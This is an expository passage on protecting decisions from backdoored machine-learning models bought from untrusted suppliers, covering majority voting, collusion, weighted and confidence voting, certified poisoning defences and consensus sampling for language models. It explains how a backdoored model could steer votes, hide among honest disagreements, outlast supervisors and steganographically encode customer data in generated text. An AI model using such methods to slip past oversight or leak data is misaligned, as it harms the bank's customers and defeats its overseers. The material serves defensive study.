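The bank can require more of the models to agree. Littlewood and Strigini note that a designer can adjust the size of the majority, trading the risk that the "bad guys" decide the outcome against the risk of reaching no decision. If the bank requires all three models to approve a loan, the risk without a shared cause falls from about 0.0015 to about 0.00002, but with the shared cause it is still 0.001. A single model can then block any loan. If each clean model wrongly refuses 2% of good applicants and their errors are unrelated, the bank turns away, or sends to a clerk,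 about 6% of good applicants.

### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured p. It is a judgement about the chance that someone has got into a particular supplier, and no test of the supplier's model can settle it. Littlewood and Strigini call this kind of probability a "strength of belief". They point out that there is plenty of data on vandalism by large crowds, but that extrapolating from past cases to a one-off attack by a hostile government is close to impossible. A buyer who worries about undetectable backdoors is mostly worried about attackers like hostile governments.

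They still think the exercise is worthwhile because some comparisons hold for a wide range of values. For example, if there is no shared cause and clean models make no mistakes, the gain from a two-out-of-three vote is roughly 1/(3p), or about 330 times when p is 0.001 and 3.6 times when p is 0.1. The vote therefore helps less as the bank's trust in its suppliers falls.

Treating the compromises as independent is also a judgement, and it can be wrong even if the suppliers share no data or tools. Suppose that one attacker in ten is skilled enough to get into any given supplier with probability 0.1, and that the rest never succeed. The average p is still 0.01, but the vote fails with probability 0.1 × 0.028 = 0.0028. This is more than nine times the figure for independent compromise, because an attacker who has got into one supplier must be one of the skilled ones. Uneven skill among attackers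 correlates compromises in the same way that uneven difficulty among inputs correlates honest errors.

Attacking one component can also make success against the others less likely. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, any one of which is meant to be enough to keep the service going. An enemy with limited resources who attacks the buildings is unlikely to disable all 13, because the more he uses on one, the less he has for the others. If he has to guess a separate password for each server, the work is 13 times as great. But if he finds a defect that opens a back door in all of them, the extra servers add almost no work. The same is true of the bank's suppliers. Bribing an engineer at each of two companies takes about twice the effort of bribing one, but corrupting a tool that both companies use takes no more effort than corrupting it for one.

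Littlewood and Strigini also describe choosing defences with complementary weaknesses, which they call "tailored diversity". Suppose supplier A is careless about its staff, so that bribery works there with probability 0.018 and hacking with probability 0.002, while at supplier B these probabilities are reversed. An attacker who only knows how to bribe compromises both with probability 0.018 × 0.002 = 0.000036. If both suppliers were careless about staff, his chance would be 0.000324, nine times as high. But a competent attacker can bribe someone at A and hack into B, which also gives him a chance of 0.000324. Tailored diversity is therefore useful against attackers who specialise in one method, but much less useful against an intelligence service.

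### The same idea in chip design

Chip designers have faced a similar problem because they license many of a chip's circuit blocks from outside vendors. A block may contain a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit that does nothing until some rare condition occurs. Most detection methods compare a suspect chip with a trusted one, but no trusted copy of a licensed block exists. In *Building trustworthy systems using untrusted components*, Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri proposed duplication, diversity and isolation instead. The designer buys the same block from two vendors, runs the same operation on both, and compares the results.

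Cui, Ma and colleagues (2014), in *High-level synthesis for run-time hardware Trojan detection and recovery*, assume that no test after manufacture can guarantee a chip is free of Trojans, so detection and recovery have to happen while the chip is running. When two results disagree, their system reassigns the operation to blocks from other vendors and continues. They also worked out how to do this with as few different blocks as possible, to keep the cost down. Li and Carrion Schafer (2015), in *Temperature-triggered Behavioral IPs HW Trojan Detection Method with FPGAs*, object that duplicating every block is expensive, that the method needs several vendors to sell each block, and that Cui and colleagues do not clearly explain how the chip would reassign the work while running.

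All of this depends on the same judgement the bank has to make. *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* (2020) calls it "highly unlikely" that two vendors would implement the same Trojan, which is plausible but an assumption.

Tampering is also easier to detect in chips than in models, because circuits have exact answers. Two correctly working multipliers always give the same product, so a single mismatch is good evidence of a fault or a Trojan. Loan classifiers regularly disagree even when none has a backdoor, and an attacker can hide among those disagreements.

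Putting the same backdoor in every version defeats a vote only if the copies activate together. Li and Carrion Schafer generated three versions of one circuit from a single description, so all three contained the same Trojan, which corrupted the output at 45°C. But the versions used different amounts of power and heated up at different speeds, so the Trojan activated after 318 seconds in one, 352 in another and 390 in the third, and comparing the outputs revealed it.

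The bank could try something similar by altering the application slightly before each model receives it. For example, it could round the requested amount differently each time, so that a trigger in the low-order digits might survive for one model but not the others. But a supplier who knows how the bank alters its inputs can design a trigger that survives the changes. Goldwasser and colleagues give the same warning about adding noise to inputs.

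### Collusion and combined triggers

With three suppliers, two can collude by building the same trigger into their models and outvoting the clean one whenever they like. If each pair of suppliers colludes with probability 0.0001, the three possible pairs add about 0.0003 to the risk, the same amount as two suppliers being compromised independently. Adding suppliers helps against this, because two colluders are one vote short when there are five suppliers and three votes are needed. Extra suppliers do not help if a common owner or a government can give orders to all five.

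Unrelated attackers are much less dangerous, because each one's key triggers only the model that attacker backdoored. The security of the vote depends mainly on how many models one person can trigger with one input, and much less on the total number of backdoors.

Different triggers stop protecting the bank if one party holds two of the keys and can put both triggers into the same application. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that triggers can share an input in image classification. The researchers planted up to ten kinds of trigger by poisoning training images, either in different parts of the data or one after another, and found that the resulting backdoors could coexist. Merging several trigger patterns into one image made the attack more effective.

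In tests by Li and colleagues, one trigger sometimes activated a backdoor planted with a different trigger. That is a worry for the bank, which relies on one attacker's trigger having no effect on another attacker's model. But these tests used a single model whose training data contained both triggers, and models from two suppliers may well behave differently.

Backdoors made from digital signatures are harder to combine. Suppose supplier A's model looks for a signature hidden in the income field, supplier B's model looks for one in the requested amount, and each signature covers every other field on the form. If a fraudster buys A's profile-cleaning service and then B's, only B's signature will be valid, because B's changes altered what A had signed. Going back to A breaks B's signature in the same way. Suppliers who don't coordinate will therefore invalidate each other's signatures, but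 someone who planted both backdoors can easily avoid this by making each signature cover only fields that hold neither signature.

So combining triggers takes planning, at least for this kind of backdoor. The 0.0003 figure for double compromise is based on the assumption that one attacker planted both backdoors, and it overstates the risk if they were planted by attackers who aren't working together.

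### Inputs that also fool a clean model

An attacker who has one backdoored model can try to make a clean model err instead of waiting for it to make a mistake. He can do this with an adversarial example, an input altered slightly so that an honest model gets it wrong. He probably can't see the clean suppliers' weights, so he designs the alteration on a model of his own and hopes that it transfers, meaning that it also fools models he did not use. Then he adds the trigger for the backdoored model.

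There are reasons to expect some transfer. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists several explanations, including that different models respond in similar directions to small changes in the input, make errors in partly overlapping regions of input space, and rely on the same patterns in the data, some of which people do not perceive.

How often an attack designed on one classifier also fools others depends heavily on how one measures it. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) designed attacks on one classifier and tested them on three others with different architectures, using 500 images that all the classifiers had labelled correctly. When they let each colour value change by up to 16/255 of its full range and counted any wrong answer as a success, the best of seven attacks fooled the other classifiers 71.9% of the time on average. Designing the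 same attack on a different classifier raised this to 95.5%.

Wang and colleagues think that such large changes partly just damage the picture. With changes of up to 4/255, the best average was 14.3%. When the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label, the best average was 11.7% with the large changes and 0.3% with the small ones.

Which of these numbers applies to a vote depends on how many answers are possible. If a backdoored model reads a stop sign as a particular speed limit, the attacker needs a clean model to make the same mistake, and the 0.3% figure is quite reassuring. In a yes-or-no decision, any mistake gives the attacker the answer he wants. If e were 0.143 instead of 0.02, the attack on the bank would succeed with a probability of about 0.008 even with no shared cause, and the vote would remove only about a fifth of the risk from a backdoor. The 0.143 figure is only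 a rough guide because it comes from images, where an attacker can adjust many thousands of values, while a loan form has a handful, but it gives an idea of how much the vote's benefit depends on e.

The bank could ask its suppliers for models trained to resist adversarial examples. That works well against an attacker who designs his input on an ordinary model. When Wang and colleagues tried this with two networks of the same architecture, one ordinary and one trained for robustness, no attack fooled the robust one more than 2.2% of the time. But robust models share weaknesses. Among four of them, a plain attack transferred 5.8% of the time, about as often as the most elaborate one. Defences that clean up an image before an ordinary classifier receives it did much worse. An attack designed on one such filter, using small changes to the image, got past the others 80.4% of the time on average.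 All the filters fed the same classifier, which may account for some of this, although Wang and colleagues found weak transfer between some filters in the same set-up. Three suppliers who all add the same type of defence may be easier to fool together than their separate test results suggest.

Using models that work in completely different ways does not guarantee safety either. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (*Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, 2026) designed adversarial images on a neural network and tested them on simpler classifiers that use hand-designed descriptions of the edges in a picture. The classifiers lost between 16.6% and 59.1% of their original accuracy. They were poor to begin with, though. The four classical ones got only 23% to 41% of images right in cross-validation on a ten-class task, so the experiment is weak evidence about two good models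 that work differently.

### Does voting itself resist adversarial examples?

Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) found in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* that a majority vote made image classifiers a little harder to fool. They combined three classifiers, each trained with a different defence, and let the attacker see all of them. The best single model classified 54.86% of the altered images correctly, and the majority vote 57.32%. Choosing the best three from a pool of seven raised the vote's accuracy to 59.8%. Others had broken several earlier defences that combined models, so Devvrit and colleagues designed new attacks against voting. The strongest one alters the image in small steps, each aimed at the model with the least confidence in the right answer. An attacker who already controls one of three votes needs the attack to work on only one of the other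 two models.

Adding up the models' scores for each class instead of counting votes lowered accuracy to 51.9%, below that of the best single model. In most of the successful attacks, only one of the three models was wrong, but its scores were extreme enough to outweigh the other two. This matters more when a supplier may be dishonest, because he can make a backdoored model return any score. Even averaging probabilities is unsafe, so the voter should count answers. If two clean models each give a probability of 0.3 that a loan is good and the backdoored one gives 1, the average is 0.53 and the bank approves a loan that both clean models would refuse.

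*n-ML* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2019) was inspired by N-version design but goes further, training the classifiers specifically to respond differently to adversarial examples. It reports better resistance than the best defences of the time, with roughly the same accuracy on clean images. But someone has to coordinate the training, which is a problem for the bank. A company that trains all the classifiers so that their errors differ can also put a backdoor in every one. Using separate suppliers avoids that, but then nobody is arranging for the errors to differ.

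### What a vote does not protect

All the calculations so far concern integrity, meaning whether the bank's decision is right. Adding suppliers to make that decision safer weakens confidentiality, because every supplier that runs a model as a service receives every application, including names, incomes and addresses, and one dishonest supplier is enough to leak them. With p = 0.01, the chance that at least one of three suppliers is compromised is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, compared with 1% for a single supplier.

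*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem in cryptographic hardware, where the main thing to protect is a secret key. If several chips each held a copy of the key, any one of them could leak it. The paper's design instead gives each chip only a share, and the chips sign or decrypt together without ever putting the key in one place. An attacker has to control all k chips in a group to recover it. If each chip is compromised independently with probability p, the risk of losing the key is pᵏ. For three chips and p = 0.01, that is one in a million, compared with about 3% if each chip held a copy. The prototype has 120 chips, and the design does not require trusting the chip that passes messages between the others.

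They admit that a company buying ready-made chips cannot easily estimate p, and recommend larger groups and separate factories instead. The method relies on the mathematics of signing and decryption, which lets each chip do part of the work on its own share, but a loan classifier normally needs the whole application. The bank can leave out fields that the models don't need, such as the name, or run the models on its own computers with no outside connection if the suppliers are willing to hand them over. A model that runs there can still influence decisions but has no easy way to send data out.

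Letting a model act before the vote is a more serious gap. Littlewood and Strigini describe a set of servers in which an attacker who gets into one can quietly corrupt the rest. Adding servers to such a set makes it less secure. The same happens if the bank uses three language models as assistants, gives each one direct access to its customer database, and votes only on their final recommendations. A backdoored assistant can change a record or copy a file as soon as it meets the trigger, and the other two can't undo that by voting. The attacker's chance of success is then about 3%, higher than if the bank had bought one model. To benefit from the vote, the bank has to limit the models to proposing actions and let only the voter carry them out.

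## Voting among classifiers from different sources

When only the voter can carry out actions, the harm a backdoored model can do depends on the rule the voter uses to combine the models' outputs. For models that output a label, such as "approve" or "speed limit 60", the voter can require unanimity, follow the majority, or give some models or answers more weight than others.

### What one backdoored model can still do

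If the system outputs a label only when all the models agree, one backdoored model can't cause a wrong output unless every clean model makes the same mistake. But the attacker can use the backdoored model to force an abstention at any time, so the rule works only as well as the system's fallback for abstentions.

Under a two-out-of-three vote, an attacker who has backdoored one model gains only where the two clean models disagree. The attacker can then side with the one that is wrong or, if there are more than two possible answers, give a third answer to force an abstention.

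A weighted vote gives each model a share of the total vote. A model with more than half decides every case. If each of three models has less than half, any two that agree outvote the third, so the weights only matter when all three answers differ. In those cases the model with the most weight wins, and if that model is backdoored, the attacker chooses the answer.

Confidence-weighted voting adds up the probabilities that the models give to each answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

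| Rule for three models | Can one backdoored model force a wrong answer? | Can it force an abstention? |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Only if both clean models make the same mistake | Always |
| Two out of three | Only if a clean model makes the same mistake | Only if the clean models disagree |
| Weighted vote | Always, if it has more than half the weight | No, because the rule always gives an answer |
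| Confidence-weighted vote | Whenever the clean models aren't sure enough | No, for the same reason |

For numerical outputs, the usual equivalent of a weighted vote is a weighted average. Wu, Rubaiyat and colleagues (2018), in *Model Fusion*, combined three networks that predict a car's steering angle. They designed the networks independently but used one public data set for all three. In a plain average of three, a backdoored network can shift the steering angle by 20 degrees by outputting an angle 60 degrees higher than the others. The median is safer because, if one of the three values is bad, the median always lies between the two clean ones.

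### Three models or four

If the voter is trustworthy, 2f + 1 models can outvote f bad ones, because the f + 1 clean models are a majority. Requiring unanimity prevents wrong outputs with only f + 1 models, since at least one of them is clean, but any bad model can then stop the service by disagreeing.

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* gives a higher number, 3f + 1 models to tolerate f bad ones, so four models to tolerate one. That bound applies when there is no trusted voter and the models must agree by exchanging messages. A bad model can then send different messages to different models. Suppose C sends "approve" to A and "refuse" to B. When A and B compare messages, B reports that C sent "refuse", and A can't tell whether C sent two different messages or B misreported what C sent.

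With four modules, one of them dishonest, a decision requires three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two modules, and at most one of those is dishonest. Two conflicting decisions could both pass only if an honest module voted for both, which it won't do.

The bank needs only three models, even if it doesn't trust its voter. In that case, it can run the voter on four machines that have to agree with each other. The stricter bound applies only to those machines, because the models never have to agree among themselves.

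### Why confidence is a poor basis for votes

As the earlier example of averaged probabilities showed, one backdoored model that reports complete certainty can outweigh two honest refusals, because honest models are usually less sure, particularly on borderline cases. A simple formula gives the point at which this happens. In a yes-or-no decision, let w be the backdoored model's share of the weight. If it is certain of the wrong answer, the clean models can hold it off only if their average confidence in the right one is more than

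1 / (2(1 − w))

With three equally weighted models, the clean models need more than 75% confidence. This threshold rises quickly with the weight of the backdoored model.

| Backdoored model's share of the weight | How sure the clean models must be on average |
|---|---|
| 0.126 | 57% |
| 0.301 | 72% |
| 0.419 | 86% |
| 0.573 | they lose even at 100% |

All these shares except 0.419 are the weights that Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, gave to three image classifiers. They trained AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 on the same German traffic signs, so all three models came from one laboratory and one training set. They gave each model a risk score based on how dangerous its mistakes were. Misreading a speed limit of 30 as 80 counted as ten times worse than a mistake with minor effects, and a harmless mix-up counted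 as zero. Each model's weight was inversely proportional to its risk score.

EfficientNetB0 did best and got a weight of 0.573, more than the other two models combined, so it decides every weighted vote on labels. Consistent with this, the weighted vote and EfficientNetB0 alone had identical scores on two data sets in the later tests on unaltered images. On the German data set, both got 98.16% right, with 16 dangerous mistakes and 25 minor ones.

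This is risky if a supplier may be dishonest, because it can control the vote by delivering a much better model than its rivals. If its two rivals have equal risk scores, a score less than half of each rival's is enough. The buyer can prevent this by capping every weight below one half.

Confidence is useful information when the models are honest. On unaltered images, the confidence-weighted vote was right 98.40% of the time and made 11 dangerous mistakes. The best single model was right 98.13% of the time and a plain majority vote 97.88%, each with 17 dangerous mistakes. These differences are small on 6,315 images, but they all favor the confidence-weighted vote.

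Gao and colleagues also tested the votes under attack, but with adversarial examples instead of backdoors. An attack that altered each image in ten small steps reduced the single models to between 47% and 57% accuracy, while every voting rule stayed between 60% and 63%. Some of that advantage probably comes from an easier test. If EfficientNetB0's weight stayed above one half, the weighted label vote always gave the same answer as EfficientNetB0 alone. Yet the vote scored 60.7% and EfficientNetB0 scored only 55.5% when tested by itself, so the images used against the votes were probably not the ones designed against that model.

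The same test also shows how much it matters which model's answer is the fallback when all three disagree. The majority rule used AlexNet's, although AlexNet was the weakest model. Gao and colleagues also tried weights suggested by GPT-4o, a language model, which were 0.206, 0.375 and 0.419. With those weights any two models outvote the third, so the result differs from a majority vote only when all three disagree, in which case EfficientNetB0's answer is used. Under the ten-step attack, the majority rule made 338 dangerous mistakes and the vote with GPT-4o's weights made 63. If the weights were about the same in this test as in the first one, the choice of fallback alone accounts for about 275 dangerous mistakes. A backdoored AlexNet would have been worse still, because an attacker could then have decided the outcome by getting the other two models to disagree.

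### Driving with damaged models

In *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems* (2024), Wen, Mendonça and colleagues put one, two or three object detectors into a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The car had to follow another vehicle along a single-lane route without hitting it. The voter accepted a detection only if two detectors gave the object the same label and the overlap between their boxes was more than 80% of the area they covered together.

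The researchers compromised a detector by changing a weight at random in a randomly chosen layer, and left the damage in place for the whole run. They drove each configuration ten times.

| Detectors running | Runs with a collision (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| One, undamaged | 0 |
| One, damaged | 9 |
| Two, undamaged | 0 |
| Two, one of them damaged | 6 or 7 |
| Two, both damaged | 9 |
| Three, undamaged | 0 |
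| Three, one damaged | 0 |
| Three, two damaged | 5 or 7 |
| Three, all damaged | 8 |

Where there are two numbers, the researchers tried two combinations of detectors.

Cars with two detectors, one of them damaged, did badly because the voter gave no output when the detectors disagreed. The car then kept its speed and steering and ran into the vehicle in front. These cars had their first collision at about frame 65 on average, earlier than cars with a single damaged detector, which had theirs between frames 89 and 119. An attacker with a backdoor in one of two models could cause the same crash by making the models disagree. A three-detector system avoids this as long as the two clean detectors agree.

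With one of the three detectors damaged, there were no collisions in 20 runs. This is encouraging, but the true collision rate could still be as high as 14%. The researchers tested only one short route.

Random damage is also a poor stand-in for a backdoor. Two damaged detectors are unlikely to draw boxes in the same odd places, so the voter often gave no output when two were damaged. Two detectors with the same backdoor would agree and win the vote every time, so the 5 or 7 collisions in ten runs are too optimistic for that case. The models don't represent different suppliers either. All three detectors were sizes of one product, YOLOv5, and in the tests with one damaged detector out of three, the damaged one was a copy of one of the other two.

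### Restoring models and swapping them

In *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems* (2025), Wen and colleagues added a mechanism that reloads one of the three models from protected memory at regular intervals, whether or not a fault has been detected. They drove eight routes in the CARLA simulator five times each. Each run lasted about 30 seconds, and a model was damaged after eight seconds on average. The car had no collisions in the 40 runs with a reload every three seconds, but collided in 33 of 40 without reloads. On one route they also tested longer intervals, and the car crashed in one of five runs with reloads every five seconds, two of five with reloads every seven seconds, and three of five with reloads every nine seconds.

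The simulation was set to favour damaged models two times out of three when choosing which one to reload, and a real system would need some way of recognising them to do the same. The bigger problem for a buyer worried about her suppliers is that reloading restores the model as the supplier delivered it, including any backdoor the supplier planted. Reloading helps against random hardware faults and against an attacker who corrupts the model's memory after delivery.

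Wen and colleagues also calculated the reliability of such systems from error rates they had measured on traffic signs. With reloads, the calculated reliability was 0.967 for two models that must agree and 0.953 for a majority vote of three. Two models score higher because the calculation doesn't count a skipped decision as a failure, and Wen and colleagues warn that the result won't hold where skipping is unsafe, as in their driving tests. The exact figures don't deserve much weight, because the formulas wrongly rate three damaged models (0.927) as more reliable than two healthy models and one damaged one (0.882).

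One suggestion is that the system could load a different model instead of the same one. Engineers in China, notably Wu Jiangxing, have developed a similar idea for network equipment, called dynamic heterogeneous redundancy, and researchers have since proposed it for neural networks. Such a system keeps a pool of differently built components, runs a few at a time, compares their outputs, and keeps changing which ones it uses.

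Suppose the bank has nine models, two of which contain the same backdoor, and three vote at any time. If the bank picks its three at random and keeps them, there is a one in twelve chance that both backdoored models are among them, and then every attack works. If it rotates the models, picking a new three for every application, each attack has a one in twelve chance, and an attacker who sends twelve applications has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Rotation is useful when a single success does limited harm and the bank will notice a run of failed attempts, but it is of little use when the attacker needs only one success.

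### Detectors that see different objects

A detector can report an object that isn't there or miss one that is. If the voter keeps only the boxes that all the detectors drew, one backdoored detector can remove a pedestrian by not drawing a box, and the car treats the road as empty. If the voter keeps every box that any detector drew, one backdoored detector can't hide an object that the others detect, but it can invent an obstacle and make the car brake. Keeping only the boxes that at least two of three detectors drew prevents both attacks, provided the two clean detectors detect the same objects.

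Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested seven detectors on images from CARLA, in all 21 pairs and all 35 groups of three. They studied only natural errors, not attacks or injected faults. One laboratory ran all the models, but the designs come from several groups, so the study is closer to a test of different suppliers than the driving experiments are.

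Three of the detectors were versions of YOLO from one developer. On average, all three failed together on about 13% of objects, either missing them or reporting something false. This fell to about 5% for the most complementary group, which had three unrelated designs (RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD). Adding another model from the same family did little to cover the errors of the first. Nagao and Machida therefore recommend picking a third detector that is seldom right on the same objects as the first two. They found this a better guide than how well the third detector complements either of the others alone.

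A two-out-of-three rule lowered accuracy slightly. The best single detector scored 0.588 on mean average precision, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1, while the best of the 35 groups under a two-out-of-three vote scored 0.571. Keeping every box did slightly better, with a best score of 0.593, but that rule lets one bad detector report objects that aren't there. With the two-out-of-three rule, the buyer gives up some everyday accuracy for protection against an attack that may never come, although a loss of 0.017 seems modest.

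They also ran one detector on pictures from up to five cameras. The share of objects it got right from at least one camera rose from 81% to 90%. But a backdoor in that detector would respond to the trigger from every camera that could see it, so adding cameras does not replace adding suppliers.

### False alarms

Since clean models disagree so often, a disagreement is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose that clean models disagree on 3% of inputs and that one input in a million contains a trigger. A million inputs will then include about 30,000 harmless disagreements and one attack. Even if every attack causes a disagreement, the chance that a given disagreement is an attack is about one in 30,000. A clerk who spends five minutes on each disagreement would work 2,500 hours, well over a working year, for each attack he might find. Half of all disagreements would be attacks only if the clean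 models disagreed on just one input in a million.

Classifiers disagreed on more than 3% of images in both of these tests. In the traffic-sign tests, AlexNet got 94.2% of images right and EfficientNetB0 got 98.1%, so they must have disagreed on at least 3.9%. In Nagao and Machida's test of YOLOv8n with RT-DETR, at least one model handled the whole image correctly 71.0% of the time, and both did 58.4% of the time. Exactly one was therefore right on 12.6% of images, which alone would mean 126,000 false alarms per attack.

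If an attacker who controls supplier A's model wants a loan, A will approve and the other two models will refuse, so the bank can narrow its search to that pattern. This is one of six possible splits among three models, so if all six are equally common, about 5,000 of the 30,000 harmless cases will still match it. The bank also doesn't know in advance which supplier to watch.

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* proposes a supervisor that restarts or replaces a module if the others outvote it too often. With these numbers, each model is outvoted on about 10,000 of every million inputs without any backdoor being used, and a single use of the backdoor adds one more. The supervisor would be far more likely to remove a model that has no backdoor but disagrees with the others more often, perhaps because it is the only one that gets certain cases right, than to remove the backdoored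 one.

A two-out-of-three vote can still block the attack. False alarms are a bigger problem when the vote must be unanimous, because each one sends a case to the fallback. If a car's camera takes 20 pictures a second, a 3% disagreement rate means a skipped decision every 1.7 seconds on average. In practice the skipped decisions would come in runs, because consecutive pictures look alike. Designers of safety-critical systems usually limit how many decisions in a row the system may skip, and an attacker who can keep a trigger in view can force the system past that limit.

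### Guarantees from the vote count

The argument so far has assumed that clean models are right. Another guarantee does not need this assumption, and the voter can work it out for each input from the votes. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi introduced it in 2020 with Deep Partition Aggregation, a defence against data poisoning.

The defender splits the training data into k separate parts, using a fixed rule that looks only at the example itself, and trains one model on each part. The models then vote. An attacker who adds or removes one training example affects only one part, so he can change at most one vote. (Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, so it can affect two.) Each changed vote narrows the lead by at most two, because the winner may lose a vote and the runner-up gain it. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the result therefore can't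 change unless the attacker adds or removes more than

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

examples, where the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 50 models vote on a loan application, 34 to refuse it and 16 to approve it. If the attacker changes eight votes, the count is 26 to 24 and the bank still refuses. If he changes nine, the vote is tied. The refusal is therefore safe against eight added examples, or nine if the bank refuses on a tie. This guarantee holds for any poisoned examples, including ones that plant a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

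The bank can apply the same count to its three suppliers. If all three models give the same answer, as they do on 97% of applications, the lead is three and r is 1, so one dishonest supplier cannot have changed the result. If the vote is two to one, r is 0. A unanimous answer can still be wrong, because all three models may have made the same honest mistake.

With 50 models the guarantee is stronger, but each model is trained on only one fiftieth of the data, so the models are less accurate and disagree more. How much accuracy and agreement fall depends on the task. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for half of the test images against more than 500 added examples on MNIST, an easily learned set of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

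Two later methods each raised the share of test images with a guarantee by a few percentage points. Finite Aggregation (2022) trains each model on more data by letting the parts overlap, while ensuring that one poisoned example still reaches only a few models. Run-Off Election (2023) adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading answers. Neither method changes the basic trade-off between the number of models and the amount of data each one is trained on.

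All of these guarantees assume that whoever trains the models is honest. *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022) addresses this limitation by having each data owner train its own model.

Secure multiparty computation lets organisations train a model together without showing each other their data. Each owner splits its data into shares and sends them to several servers, which do the calculation together without any one of them seeing the data. However, the servers can't spot poisoned data in this form. When 20 owners trained a single model on their combined data, an attacker who controlled one owner's data made a backdoor work 100% of the time.

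In SafeNet, each owner trains a model on its own data and sends shares of the finished model to the servers. The servers discard models that do badly on a pooled set of validation examples and take a majority vote of the rest. An attacker who controls t owners has at most t votes, even if those owners tamper with their models directly. A buyer of models from several suppliers wants this guarantee. The accuracy filter doesn't help much against backdoors.

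Chaudhari and colleagues planted real backdoors by data poisoning and report that SafeNet greatly reduced their success when the attacker controlled up to nine of the 20 owners. The owners were simulated, so the tests don't show whether separate organisations would be compromised separately. The protection weakens as the attacker controls more owners. With three bad owners, 17 clean models remain, and the attacker needs eight of them to make the mistake he wants. With nine bad owners, 11 clean models remain, so one such mistake produces a tie and two give the attacker a majority.

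SafeNet also takes less time and communication to train than a joint model, because the owners do the training on their own machines. For one neural network, it was 39 times as fast as an existing joint-training system and needed a thirty-sixth of the communication. The servers also run the models on shares of the input, which addresses the confidentiality problem of using several suppliers. The bank could have 20 models judge an application without revealing the customer's income to any single server, provided that the servers don't collude.

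## Requiring agreement when models generate text, code or images

The voting rules for labels work because honest models often give exactly the same answer. That stops being true when the bank asks three models to write a letter explaining why it refused a loan. Suppose the letter has 100 places with two equally good wordings. Two honest models that choose at random will write the same letter with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A voter that compares the letters word for word will therefore abstain almost every time, even if none of the models has a backdoor.

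The bank could ask a fourth model whether the letters mean the same thing and send one of them if they do, but the fourth model may have a backdoor too. Even if the letters do mean the same thing, a backdoored model can write a good letter and use the 100 choices of wording to encode the customer's income for an accomplice who sees the letter. Hiding a message in ordinary text or images is known as steganography. Kalai and colleagues point to proofs that nobody can detect it from the output alone if the sender does it well, and some security holes in long programs are just as hard to find.

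### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues compare the probabilities models assign to texts, as well as the texts themselves. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. A letter that secretly encodes an income looks ordinary, but the model that wrote it usually assigns it a far higher probability than the other models do.

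Consensus sampling needs three numbers: the number of models k, the number of those models s that the buyer assumes are safe, and the maximum number of rounds R. Each round has three steps.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it generate a candidate.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to that candidate.
3. Accept the candidate with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest numbers divided by the mean of all k.

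If the candidate fails, a new round begins. After R failed rounds the system abstains.

Suppose there are three models, at least two of them safe. If they give a candidate probabilities of 0.01, 0.008 and 0.9, the mean of the two smallest is 0.009 and the mean of all three is 0.306, so the candidate passes with probability 0.009/0.306, or about 0.03. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.18 and 0.22, it passes with probability 0.19/0.2, or 0.95. The probabilities of real letters are far smaller, but only their ratios affect the result.

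The probability that a model picked at random produces a given text is the mean of the probabilities that all k models assign to it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that mean, so the chance that a round outputs the text is the mean of the s smallest probabilities. With s = 2 and k = 3, a backdoored model can make a text less likely to be output, but it can't raise the chance above the average of the two clean models' probabilities, because the highest of the three is never counted.

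Over R rounds, the risk of an unsafe output is therefore at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Nobody has to define in advance which outputs are unsafe. If each clean model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a letter that encodes the customer's income, the chance of sending such a letter over ten rounds is at most one in 100,000. Picking one of the three models at random would send the coded letter a third of the time. Kalai and colleagues prove that any other rule that abstains no more often has a higher worst-case risk.

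On a yes-or-no decision, the method does about as well as a two-out-of-three vote. Suppose a backdoored model gives approval of a bank loan a probability of 100%, and two clean models each give it 2%. In each round, the bank approves the loan with probability 2%, refuses it with probability 49% (half of 98%, because the backdoored model gives refusal a probability of zero), and otherwise tries again. If it repeats this until it gets an answer, it approves about 3.9% of such loans, almost exactly the rate for a vote with the same clean models.

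The protection fails if an attacker has planted the same backdoor in more than k − s models. If two of the three models contain it, they may each give a harmful text a probability of 0.9, while the third gives it a probability near zero. The two smallest probabilities average 0.45, so the method outputs the text in almost half of first rounds. The protection also fails against a jailbreak that works on the clean models. If a jailbreak raises their risk from one in a million to 30%, a bound of R times 30% gives no protection.

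This assumes that each model's output is sampled from its reported probabilities, which may not hold if the supplier runs the model as a service. A dishonest supplier could return the harmful text every time and claim that its model gives the text the same tiny probability as the other two do. The ratio would then be 1, and the sampler would release the text whenever it picked that supplier. The bank can prevent this by running the weights on its own computers and drawing the tokens itself.

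### How much a hidden message can carry

Consensus sampling also limits steganography. Kalai and colleagues show that it gives the same results as the simpler procedure of drawing R candidates from the safe models alone, then letting the unsafe models influence only which candidate is output, or whether none is. The unsafe models therefore affect only a choice among R + 1 options, which can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 4, this is about 2.3 bits, while a 20-digit card number takes 67 bits.

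The limit applies only to what the unsafe models add. If the customer's income is in the prompt, a clean model may well mention it in the letter, and consensus sampling will not stop that.

### Overlap

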